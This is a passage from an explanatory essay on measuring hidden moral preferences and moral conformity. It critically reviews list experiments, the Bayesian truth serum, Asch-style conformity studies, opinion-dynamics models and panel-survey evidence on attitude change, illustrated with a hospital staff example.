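| Support for an authoritarian regime, where researchers expected overstatement | 21 | +14.2 |

Across all topics, the average was −3.5 points where researchers expected understatement and +12 where they expected overstatement. (These figures match *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several numbers in the article's text.) The result for racial prejudice would suggest that people claimed to be more prejudiced than they were, the opposite of what researchers expected, but it isn't distinguishable from zero. People may hide less prejudice than researchers assumed. The lists also may not have concealed their answers well enough, or people may have been hiding the prejudice from themselves, which no list can prevent.

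A direct question is often the better choice because its bias is usually modest and list experiments are noisy. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate on average only if the direct question is off by more than about 5.6 points.

A list experiment, like randomised response, estimates the share of a group that holds a view but can't identify which members hold it. If 30 per cent of the staff privately favoured L both before and after a discussion, nobody may have changed their mind, or ten people may have switched to L while ten others switched away from it. An investigator couldn't use either method to find out whether Ana was among those who switched.

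### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It leaves each answer attached to the person who gave it and tries to make honesty pay. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who gives answer *k* receives

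score = ln(*f*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ),

where *f*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share, and *q*ⱼ is her own prediction for answer *j*. The sum rewards accurate predictions. It is never above zero, and it equals zero when her predictions are exactly right. The positive number α sets how much accuracy counts.

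This works because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do. Suppose everybody at a large hospital starts out thinking it equally likely that 30 or 70 per cent of the staff favour L. Ana favours L and treats her own view as evidence, so she now thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the higher figure is right. Her prediction is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 per cent. By the same reasoning, someone who favours the parent predicts 42 per cent for L. If everybody else answers honestly, the first part of Ana's score will be:

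| True share favouring L | If she answers "L" | If she answers "the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.28 | −0.43 |
| 30% | −0.43 | +0.28 |

Given her beliefs, she can expect about 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = +0.07 for an honest answer and −0.22 for a dishonest one.

The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that the group is large and that its members start with the same beliefs about how common each view might be. It also assumes that people who share a view draw the same conclusion from it about everybody else, and that people with different views draw different conclusions. Finally, each person must want a high score and expect the others to be honest. Honesty is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie.

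These assumptions fit hidden moral preferences badly. Under pluralistic ignorance, Ana thinks her view is unusual and doesn't treat it as evidence about her colleagues, so she has no reason to expect that "L" will be surprisingly common. If her colleagues can see her answer, the reward for a high score must also matter more to her than her reputation. A high score also doesn't prove that she was honest. In the example, she would score −0.43 for telling the truth if only 30 per cent of the staff agreed with her.

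Researchers have proposed many related scoring rules since 2004. In a review of these rules, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. That seems right for a hospital, where few staff would follow the argument that honest answers score best. An investigator could tell them this, but they would then have to trust the investigator, much as they would with a promise of anonymity.

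### What an honest answer leaves out

If one of these methods worked perfectly, Ana would have no reason to deceive her colleagues and would say exactly what she believed she preferred. She could still be mistaken, because the method doesn't improve her knowledge of herself. She might sincerely report that she ranks patients by years of life, although her choices show that she favours parents whenever the difference in years is small.

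Blair and colleagues define sensitivity bias as the gap between a person's answer and their true value, and they acknowledge that this assumes each person has exactly one true value. But people with no view can still answer the question. Suppose 20 per cent of the staff think that years should count for more than children, another 20 per cent have never thought about it and answer at random, and the rest disagree. Randomised response would put the share who hold the view at 30 per cent, even if nobody lied.

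Complete honesty also wouldn't settle which standard of a real preference the investigator should use.

### Hiding a view for a long time

Kuran also argues that when many people hide a view for long enough, private preferences change as well as public ones. To pretend convincingly, Ana has to give reasons for choosing the parent and keep quiet about the reasons for choosing L. If all her colleagues do the same, the case for L drops out of conversation. New staff hear only the case for the parent and come to favour parents sincerely. Once the older staff retire, there may be nobody left who is hiding a preference for L.

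Kuran expects this to happen mainly where people depend on others for what they know and nobody openly dissents any more. It should be less likely on a ward where staff see for themselves what a patient gains from a transplant. In his 1991 article *Now out of Never*, on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising, though not about what they wanted.

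Much of Kuran's evidence for the long-term claim comes from history, where it is hard to separate the effects of falsification from those of propaganda or ordinary persuasion. A study of college drinking by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller offers some support on a smaller scale. Students believed that their peers were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves, although their actual comfort levels were similar. Over a semester, the men's private attitudes moved toward what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. So misjudging what others think can change some people's private views, but the study doesn't show that the change happened because people were afraid to voice their arguments, which is the main step in Kuran's account.

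If Kuran is right, the timing of a secret ballot matters a great deal. A ballot held during Ana's first year on the ward might reveal a hidden majority for L, while one held thirty years later might find a majority who sincerely favor the parent, most of whom had never heard anyone argue for L.

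## Conformity in moral judgment

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch designed the best-known experiment on whether a person will give way to a unanimous group. A participant sat with several other people, and each of them said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were confederates working for the experimenter, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Although the right answer was obvious, about a third of participants' answers on those trials matched the group's wrong answer, and three-quarters of participants went along at least once, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*.

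The result has held up well. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, cite a recent replication with a rate of 33 per cent and a meta-analysis of 125 such studies that found a large average effect.

Asch also asked participants why they had conformed. Most either thought they must have misread the lines or didn't want to seem out of step, and a few appeared not to know that their answers were wrong. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two common reasons by putting partitions between students, and most of the influence remained when the students couldn't see one another.

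Asch knew which line was the right length, so he could treat a wrong answer as a sign of influence. The right answer to a moral question can't be measured this way. If Ana chooses the parent after her colleagues do, an experimenter needs some idea of what she would have said without them to tell whether they influenced her. As a baseline, researchers have used a control group who answer alone, the participant's own earlier answer, and norms that almost everybody accepts.

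### People in groups and people alone

In 2013, Kundu and Cummins applied Asch's procedure to moral dilemmas. Participants decided whether actions were permissible, either in private or among confederates, and their judgments moved toward those of the confederates. Capuano and Chekroun describe the effect as strong, but the study had only 33 participants, so a few unusual people could have greatly changed the size of the effect.

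Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger version over Zoom with 120 adults in Poland. They randomly assigned some to answer alone and the rest to answer fifth, after four actors posing as participants. Everyone judged twelve dilemmas aloud. On eight, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. On the other four, the actors either disagreed with one another or gave the obvious answer, to make the group look natural. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, none had realised that the study was about conformity.

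The table shows the share of people who said yes to each of the eight questions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Is it acceptable to... | All four actors said | Yes, alone | Yes, after the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs? | No | 70% | 60% |
| stop a partner from torturing an art thief? | No | 77% | 63% |
| shoot a dying crewman to save oxygen for the others? | No | 68% | 57% |
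| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 78% | 62%* |
| stop a waiter from serving a tyrant a dish that would kill him? | Yes | 60% | 68% |
| end one patient's life-saving dialysis to spare two others nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23%* |
| send a daughter into abusive work to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17%* |
| kill a healthy man to save five people with his organs? | Yes | 0% | 15%* |

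(The paper labels these figures as utilitarian answers, meaning answers that favour the greatest overall benefit. But they fit the share of people who said yes, and in the torture case, yes meant stopping the torture.)

The actors' influence was about the same size on all eight dilemmas, although it was statistically significant on only four, so the results don't show that some moral questions are open to conformity and others aren't. On the first question, agreement fell from 70 to 60 per cent. Assuming nobody moved away from the actors, about 10 in every 70 people who would otherwise have opposed them gave way, or 14 per cent. The same calculation gives between 15 and 21 per cent for the other seven questions. The effect was easier to detect on some questions than on others. With about 60 people in each condition, a fall of 14 points from 70 per cent would reach significance less than half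 the time, whereas a rise from zero to 15 per cent is easy to detect. The researchers found an overall effect when they analysed all eight dilemmas together, though they hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

The researchers had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are harder than comparing lines, but the rate was only about half of his. Still, nobody who answered alone approved of killing the healthy man, and about nine people approved after hearing four strangers approve. We can't tell whether those nine had changed their minds, because the researchers didn't ask for their private judgments before the meeting.

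In *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, Fedorov and Steshova (2025) repeated the experiment in Russia with 104 people aged 18 to 28. They changed the materials, using 15 situations that included sacrificial dilemmas and scenarios from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. People again answered differently among confederates than alone, whether the confederates judged by consequences or by rules and duties (the deontological side). Fedorov and Steshova conclude that moral conformity holds across cultures, which is a broad conclusion to draw from young Russians and a mostly Catholic Polish sample. Their result does make it unlikely that the Zoom effect depended on one set of dilemmas.

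An earlier study by Bostyn and Roets found that people conformed only to deontological majorities. But as Hennig and Rebholz point out in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, it measured judgments only after people had learned the majority's view, so it couldn't show how much anyone's judgment had changed.

### People and their own earlier answers

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, recorded people's judgments before they heard anyone else's. At home, 103 students at a Polish university read 20 short descriptions of behaviour, such as a teaching assistant talking back to a teacher in class, and judged whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they judged the same people aloud in a laboratory, after three confederates who always gave the opposite of the participant's first answer. Participants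 changed their answers 43 per cent of the time.

In a second study, 138 students at a British university put on a headset and answered after three avatars. They changed 30 per cent of their answers if the researchers had told them that people controlled the avatars, and 26 per cent if they believed that AI did. The difference between those two figures was not significant. (The 28 per cent in the paper's abstract combines them.)

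Neither study had a control group. The confederates opposed every first answer, so every change counted as conformity, even if the participant would have made it alone. Someone like Ana, with a steady 85 per cent chance of giving one answer, would give different answers 25.5 per cent of the time if asked twice alone, which is almost exactly the rate for the AI avatars.

Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable over a week or so, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 between first and second answers. For yes-or-no answers that split evenly, this means that 15 to 20 per cent change. Subtracting this from the reported rates leaves 23 to 28 points for the live group, 10 to 15 for the avatars supposedly controlled by people, and only 6 to 11 for the AI ones. These figures may be too high, because the researchers picked behaviour that people consider neither clearly wrong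 nor clearly fine, and answers about such behaviour are likely to be less stable than usual. So the live group probably did sway people, but it isn't clear that the avatars swayed many.

The paper's significance tests don't measure conformity well. For each description, they compare the number of people who switched from good to bad with the number who switched from bad to good, so they would not detect the confederates' influence if it changed equal numbers of answers in each direction. For the description of a cheerleader who booed her own team, 56 of 103 participants changed their answer, but the difference between the two directions was not significant (p = 0.894).

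The problem is a form of regression to the mean, in which an unusual measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If Ana's first answer was a slip, her second will probably be her usual one, and confederates who contradicted the slip will seem to have persuaded her.

Experimenters can avoid this by deciding at random what the group will say. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, had children rate how attractive faces were and then showed them peer ratings that were equally likely to be higher or lower than their own. Chance drift would affect the ratings equally in both cases. A day later, the children's new ratings had moved toward their peers', although the difference was clear only for faces they had first rated near the middle of the scale. Bocian and colleagues could have similarly told the confederates to agree with the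 participant on a randomly chosen half of the descriptions. Counting the answers that people changed even when everybody agreed with them would then have shown how much of the 43 per cent was noise.

### What people think afterwards

None of this shows whether people believe what they said in front of the group. Two experiments on that question came to opposite conclusions.

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2021), people judged moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them in small groups and agreed on a verdict, then judged them alone again. The groups' verdicts were more utilitarian than the members' private judgments, which the discussion didn't change. The paper's highlights, reprinted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2021), describe this as normative conformity, in which people consented to verdicts they didn't necessarily accept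 themselves.

Cornwell, Jago and Higgins (2019), in *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely*, used moral norms on which people in pilot tests had been almost unanimous. Participants often matched the rest of their group even when the group's judgment went against the norm. They departed from the norm on 36 per cent of the critical trials and 5 per cent of the others. These figures include participants who suspected a trick, which weakened the effect. Because the second figure is so low, noise can't explain much of the first. Participants generally came to agree in private with what they had said in public, and they reinterpreted their general values to match. In an invented example, someone who has just said that reading a friend's diary is fine might decide that real friends have no secrets from each other.

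Private opinions changed on questions with an obvious answer but not on dilemmas that divide people. We would expect the reverse from the subject matter alone, so the result probably comes from how the experiments worked.

The most likely explanation, I think, is that agreeing to a joint verdict doesn't commit a person to believing it. If Ana's ward has to choose one patient and she goes along with those who favor the parent, she has shown only that she can accept the decision. The participants in the 2019 study gave their own judgments and didn't have to agree with anyone. They couldn't tell themselves afterwards that they had merely compromised, so they had more reason to conclude that they meant what they said. This fits Kelman's comic-book experiment, where the children with more freedom changed their minds most.

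Another difference is that Keshmirian and colleagues' participants had already judged each dilemma alone, so they had an earlier answer to go back to. They may also have heard other members voice doubts during the discussion, which would make it easier to return privately to their first view.

Some of them may have been sincere both times. People in the groups reported less stress after responding, and the researchers suggest that being with others eases the discomfort of approving an act that breaks a moral rule. If so, a member could sincerely find the act acceptable in the group and unacceptable once she was alone again. In her doctoral thesis, Keshmirian discusses a related proposal that people use groups to protect themselves from the negative consequences of their decisions, including blame. Either process would produce the same results as compliance, without anyone hiding a view.

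Majority voting might also explain part of the utilitarian shift. If 60 per cent of people accept an act, and groups of five decide by majority vote, 68 per cent of the groups will accept it, even if nobody changes their mind or feels any pressure. This could make groups look more utilitarian only on dilemmas where most members already favoured the utilitarian choice, and would make them look less utilitarian on the others.

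An experiment could test the committee explanation. After the same discussion, half of the groups would agree on a joint verdict, and in the other half each member would state their own judgment aloud. Everyone would answer again in private a week later. If the explanation is right, private judgments should change more among people who stated their own judgment.

Two further studies in Capuano and Chekroun's review fall in between. Aramovich and colleagues (2012) had 170 students give opinions on torture in an online chat. The students conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they reported afterwards. Garcia and colleagues (2021) had 241 students act as jurors and vote before and after a debate. Students who changed their votes did so partly because they had come to assess the evidence differently. It seems that people who agree in public often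 partly agree in private too, and that how much they do depends on how the situation lets them explain their agreement to themselves.

### What makes people more or less likely to conform

Ambiguity makes conformity more likely. Cornwell and colleagues found more conformity on the less clear-cut issues, even though all their issues were fairly obvious. In Bocian and colleagues' live study, participants changed 52 per cent of their judgments about unfairness but only 32 per cent of those about harm, and only 7 of the 103 participants changed their answer about one description. But ambiguous cases also produce more noise, and without a control group we can't say how much of each difference is due to the confederates.

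Studies conflict on whether people conform less on moral norms than on other norms. *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that people conformed on moral norms, but less than on norms of etiquette and decency. Bocian and colleagues instead found that participants conformed about as often when judging rude behaviour, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, as when judging harm, and more often when judging unfairness. The results may depend more on the examples chosen than on the type of norm, since a blatant breach of manners is easier to judge than a mild injustice.

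Simply Psychology reports that in experiments where people judge the lengths of lines, a single dissenter sharply reduces conformity, even if the dissenter is also wrong, and that enlarging the majority beyond about three people makes little difference. The usual explanation for the dissenter's effect is normative, that people dislike being the only one holding out. But a divided group is also weaker evidence than a unanimous one, so a person who only wanted to be right would have reason to trust it less. On Ana's ward, a colleague who spoke up for a third patient, W, might free her to speak up for L by making disagreement look safe, or by showing her that the case for the parent was less obvious than it had seemed.

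People with strong moral convictions conform less. In the torture study, conviction predicted resistance both in public and in private, so these students were not resisting only because others were watching. But researchers can't randomly assign convictions, and people who feel strongly about torture have probably also thought about it more and heard the opposing arguments before, which could also explain their resistance.

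The physical presence of other people also seems to increase conformity. Lisciandra and colleagues found the clearest conformity where social presence was high, and none when participants only read the confederates' answers on a screen and replied digitally. Sun and Yu describe an experiment in which four-year-olds followed a wrong majority in 31.5 per cent of cases when they spoke aloud, but in only 9.3 per cent when they pointed in private. These results suggest that much of the conformity that experimenters record is compliance.

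Bocian and colleagues argue instead that participants who followed the AI avatars probably took their answers as information, since participants could hardly care whether an AI accepted them. That would be a clever test if the avatars had clearly influenced people, but if most of the 26 per cent was noise, there is little influence to explain.

### Confederates and colleagues

Most of these groups consisted of strangers who all agreed and gave no reasons. Ana has to keep working with her colleagues, so she has more to lose by annoying them than a student has with three people she will never see again. But her colleagues rarely all agree, so she will usually have an ally, which Asch's participants lacked. They also argue, so she may hear a reason that ought to change her mind. Studies that show people only how others voted also leave out these arguments.

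Cornwell and colleagues found a stronger effect when they excluded participants who had voiced suspicion. Excluding them is reasonable if they had seen through the deception. But someone who thinks the group's answer is absurd has reason both to doubt that the group is genuine and to refuse to go along with it, so the excluded participants may also have resisted a real group.

Because the stakes are hypothetical, the results could overstate or understate how much people conform when the stakes are real. Approving of an organ theft harms no one when there is no patient, so participants may go along with the group to avoid an awkward moment on a video call. If a real kidney depended on the answer, they might try harder to be right. That would make them more willing to contradict colleagues they thought mistaken, but also more inclined to listen to colleagues they thought well informed.

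Finally, the delays are short. Sun and Yu treat a change that lasts a day as a sign of private acceptance. A day is long enough to rule out a reaction to the people in the room, but people's changes of mind about sacrificial dilemmas tend not to last even when no group is involved. The nine or so people who approved of killing a healthy man for his organs might all have said no if asked alone a month later.

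## How groups shape moral attitudes over years

Most experiments on conformity last about an hour, but Ana may work with the same colleagues for twenty years. In that time she could get used to disagreeing with them, or they could change her views far more than four strangers on a video call could. To find out which happens, researchers need a model of how repeated contact with a group affects a person, and surveys that follow the same people for years.

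### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced a widely used model in 1990. It treats a person's next opinion as a mixture of the group's current opinions and her own starting point:

*x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*k*) + (1 − λᵢ) *u*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ(*k*) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds of discussion, and *u*ᵢ is the opinion she started with. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of her attention she gives to group member *j*, so her weights add up to 1. Her susceptibility, λᵢ, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the group to 1 for someone who gives her starting opinion no weight.

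Suppose opinions run from 0 (a patient's children shouldn't count at all) to 1 (they should be the deciding factor). Ana starts at 0.2, her colleagues stay fixed at 0.8, and in each discussion she gives equal weight to their view and her starting point. After the first discussion she is at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Her colleagues' view and her starting point don't change, so she stays at 0.5 however many discussions follow.

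If the others are influenced too, everyone's opinion shifts. Suppose Ana has just one colleague, Ben, who starts at 0.8 and gives equal weight to her opinion and his own starting point. Ana settles at 0.4 and Ben at 0.6, so they disagree less than they did at the start but still disagree. In an older model by DeGroot, people only average one another's opinions and usually end up agreeing completely, which doesn't happen in most workplaces.

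The equation doesn't depend on why the group pulls Ana toward its view. She may regard her colleagues' view and her own first view as equally good estimates of how much children should count, so averaging them would be sensible. Or she may dislike disagreeing with people. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain that the same rule follows if each person minimises a penalty that grows with her squared distance from the others and from her own starting point. With equal weights, Ana's penalty is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18 if she stays at 0.2. If she moves to 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09, the minimum.

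*Opinion Dynamics* (2025) gives a third reading, in which *u* is a fixed private opinion and *x* is only the opinion a person expresses. On this reading, Ana says 0.5 but still thinks 0.2, much like the people in Kuran's account who trade reputation against integrity.

Experiments don't settle which reading is right. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that the model has experimental support in small and medium-sized groups, and *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin, one of the model's inventors, and Bullo that no other model of this kind has had a consistent series of tests on people. But if an experimenter correctly predicted that Ana would say 0.5, Ana could have been learning, avoiding an argument or hiding her view.

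The model also does not specify whether her starting point can change. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version in which each discussion starts from the opinions people held at the end of the last one. The table compares the two versions and adds a move to a new ward where the staff's opinions are fixed at 0.3.

| Ana's starting point | After 1 discussion | After 2 | After 3 | After 1 more, on the new ward |
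|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Moves to wherever she last ended up | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the old ward's influence on Ana disappears as soon as she leaves, while in the second much of it stays with her. An investigator who met her only once on the old ward, after the first discussion, could not tell which case applied.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

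In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that a major survey dropped the question. Millions of people may have changed their minds, or they may have died and left behind younger people who had never agreed with them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, give these possibilities a mathematical form. If *y* is a person's answer and *v* is whatever affects it on one occasion, then:

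- Under settled dispositions, *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ. Each person has a stable baseline, *U*, and temporary influences wear off.
- Under active updating, *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ. Each change persists and becomes the starting point for the next.

Telling them apart takes at least three surveys of the same people. Suppose Ana answers 2 on a seven-point scale and two years later answers 6. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she updated, the best guess is 6, and her first answer no longer matters. Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

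E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

The value of φ shows how much more the second answer reveals than the first. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions and rises toward 1 if they update. The value of β shows how well the first two answers together predict the third, and is near 0 if people answer at random.

They estimated φ for 183 questions in the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions. For most of the others, φ was only slightly above 0.5.

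One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of those changes had been lasting, about half of the 257, or about 129 people, would be expected to keep their new answer at the third interview. This holds even for someone like Ana, who has a steady 85 per cent chance of choosing L, because she is as likely to change and then stick as to change and then change back (12.75 per cent each). At the third interview, 147 people kept their new answer.

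Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people showed lasting change. The true number is probably about twice that, because the 129 people expected to keep their new answer by chance include some whose change was lasting. If 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 happened to keep their new answer, the total is 37 + 110 = 147. But 37 people is under 2 per cent of the sample, and this question showed more updating than most.

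The questions with more updating tend to be those where something outside the person sustains the change. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who then expect to see her. Party membership and gun ownership also showed lasting change, as did confidence in the federal executive after a new president took office. Evidence of updating on general political views disappeared after age 30, but older people updated more on whether ageing parents should live with their children.

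The method cannot detect social influence that moves everyone's answer by the same amount in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs the change and φ stays the same. If all members of a ward became slightly and equally more favourable to parents, the method would show no updating.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with models that fit all three answers at once and can include a shift in the average. They analysed the three groups separately, giving 536 combinations of question and group. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the active-updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 176 questions put to all three groups, the settled-dispositions model fitted better in every group for 69, and the active-updating model did so for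 only three. Those three were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, not moral attitudes. (One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly attributes the 69 to active updating.)

Splitting the data into smaller groups also makes rare changes harder to detect. For 58 questions, the favoured model differed between groups. Neither method can show what share of people changed permanently.

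### What "settled" covers

A settled attitude in this sense can still produce different answers every time, as long as it returns to its baseline. That baseline can even be a tendency to guess. In the 2020 study, answers to some questions about race were so erratic that it would be odd to say they reflected a disposition. The settled model can therefore fit both someone who has no real attitude on a question and someone whose firm conviction was measured badly.

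*Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* (Klein and Stavrova, 2023) seems at first to report much more change. It uses the same American interviews and a Dutch panel that ran for up to 13 years. On most issues, people who began with extreme views changed more than moderates and tended to move toward the middle.

Regression to the mean would also produce this, since some people give an extreme answer only because of a passing mood. The timing in the American data suggests that it did. Klein and Stavrova's coefficients imply that someone who began one point from the average on gender equality was 0.62 points away after two years and 0.59 after four. People who were really becoming more moderate would probably have kept moving toward the average. If people's underlying attitudes were stable, selecting them by their first answer would produce this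 sudden drop followed by almost no change.

The researchers argue against this explanation because closely related attitudes changed together (a correlation of 0.82). They say random error would affect all attitudes alike. But a temporary influence can also affect related attitudes together. If Ana has just argued with a religious relative, she may answer all the questions about sex a little differently that day.

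Longer surveys offer more evidence of lasting change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) combined six long-running panels and found strong evidence that adults change permanently, depending partly on their earlier experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

Groups could still have a large effect on adults. These panel studies can only detect influence that changes while they are running, and most adults don't change their friends, jobs and churches every two years. In the first version of the Friedkin-Johnsen example, Ana would give 0.5 at every interview as long as she stayed on the ward. A panel study would record 0.5 as her settled disposition, even though her colleagues had moved her there from 0.2.

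### Topics people avoid discussing

If adults rarely change their attitudes permanently, a society's attitudes must change mostly through cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, asked whether this depends on how easily people can talk about a topic. They used answers to 56 World Values Survey questions, collected between 1981 and 2020, from the eight countries with the most complete data, including Japan, Mexico and Sweden. A separate group of 802 people rated how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the hardest topics to discuss in most countries.

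For each question they then compared two statistical models. The first predicts a person's answer only from when she was born. The second also lets each generation's average drift over the years. The researchers call the ratio τ:

τ = variance explained by the first model / variance explained by the second

τ is close to 1 if generations never change their minds, and close to 0 if they all start out alike and change together.

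τ was higher for harder topics, although opinions on them had not changed more overall. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty predicted a rise in τ of about 0.15. People may hold these views too deeply to revise them. They may also rarely hear what others think, so they have little reason to reconsider. Kuran's account of hidden preferences would predict something similar, because people who keep quiet about their views can't persuade anyone of them.

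The ratio τ counts any gap between generations that existed before the first survey, so it isn't the share of change that comes from replacement. A person's year of birth also partly stands in for the survey year, because later surveys include more people born recently. Suppose that adults are spread evenly from age 18 to 78, surveys are spread evenly over forty years, and all trends are straight lines. Then τ is about 0.89 even if replacement and changes of mind contribute equally to the shift in the average. A high τ can therefore occur even when many people change their minds. The surveys also interviewed new people each time, so they can't show whether any particular person changed.

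### How reinforcement can look like a fixed difference

Even a perfectly stable difference between two people need not come from a fixed disposition. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, start with an urn that contains one black ball and one red one. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely in later draws, so chance in the early draws leaves some urns mostly black and others mostly red, although they all began the same.

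A black ball stands for choosing L. On this account, Ana has no initial leaning, but each time she chooses L she becomes more likely to choose it again. The chance that her first two choices are both L is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In a population where each person instead has a fixed chance *p* of choosing L, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common, the share who choose L both times is the average of *p*², which is also 1/3. The two accounts give the same probability to every possible sequence of answers, so no number of answers could tell them apart.

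Gelastopoulos and colleagues construct a reinforcement process that produces exactly the same data as settled dispositions would. In this process, each new answer depends on the average of all the earlier ones. Kiley and Vaisey assumed that a person who updates starts from her latest answer alone. If she starts from her whole history instead, her first and second answers will predict the third equally well, and their test will classify her as settled.

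The paper argues against the simpler explanation, that people have fixed dispositions, because it makes a prediction that fails. If a person's answers varied at random around a fixed baseline, their order wouldn't matter. The researchers tested this on 25 attitude questions from another long-running American panel. On all 25 questions, people's consecutive answers were more alike than they would be in a random order (*P* < 0.001).

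Some slow change therefore seems to occur. But with over a thousand people per question, the test could detect quite small amounts of change, and it doesn't rule out fixed dispositions that drift for other reasons.

If Ana has a fixed leaning toward L, it makes little difference which ward she trained on. But if her views build on her earlier choices, her first colleagues could matter more than all the later ones, because she had few earlier choices to draw on when she was choosing alongside them. To find out which is true, someone would have to change a person's early surroundings and see what happened later.

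### Why similar friends don't prove influence

Suppose a researcher finds that nurses who favour parents mostly have friends who favour parents. Influence would explain this, but nurses may also have chosen friends who were already like them, a tendency called homophily. Or something in their shared surroundings may have affected them all, such as the death of a patient with small children.

Following the friends over time doesn't solve the problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both change weight because of their injuries. Someone who saw only the friendship and the weight changes might conclude that one student had influenced the other. Similarly, two colleagues who become friends because both have just had babies may both start to favour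 parents, even if they never discuss a patient.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that this problem is general. Observational data normally can't separate homophily, influence and the direct effect of personal traits without strong assumptions, such as that the researcher has measured every trait that affects both friendships and opinions. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ana names Ben as a friend and he doesn't name her, influence should make her opinions follow his more than his follow hers. Shalizi and Thomas show with simple examples that this asymmetry can't establish influence either.

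They also show that, conversely, influence can look like the effect of a trait. Suppose most nurses on one ward have children and most on another do not, and that having children doesn't affect their views on kidney patients. Each nurse copies her neighbours, and by chance the first ward settles on L and the second on the parent. A survey of both wards would find that nurses with children favour L, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that having children has a psychological effect on the choice.

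In 1993, the economist Charles Manski described another difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. A group's average opinion includes each member's opinion, so when Ana's view changes along with her ward's, the ward may be influencing Ana, or Ana may be influencing the ward. He compared this to watching a person and their reflection move together without knowing how mirrors work.

### Groups assigned at random

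Random assignment rules out one of these explanations, that similar people chose each other. In *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories*, students of the same sex, school and year had no say in who shared their room. Roommates could still be similar because of their surroundings, such as a gym next to their building, so the researchers adjusted for the building and its location. Where records allow, it is better to compare each student with what her roommate was like before they met. Neither the building nor the student can have affected what the roommate was like then, so this comparison also avoids the reflection problem.

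Much of this research is about health or grades. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance*, for example, covers 5,272 Chinese students in four-person rooms. Roommates' grades were more alike than those of students randomly grouped into simulated rooms. But peer effects on grades are only weak evidence about moral attitudes, because sharing a study routine is quite different from sharing a moral view.

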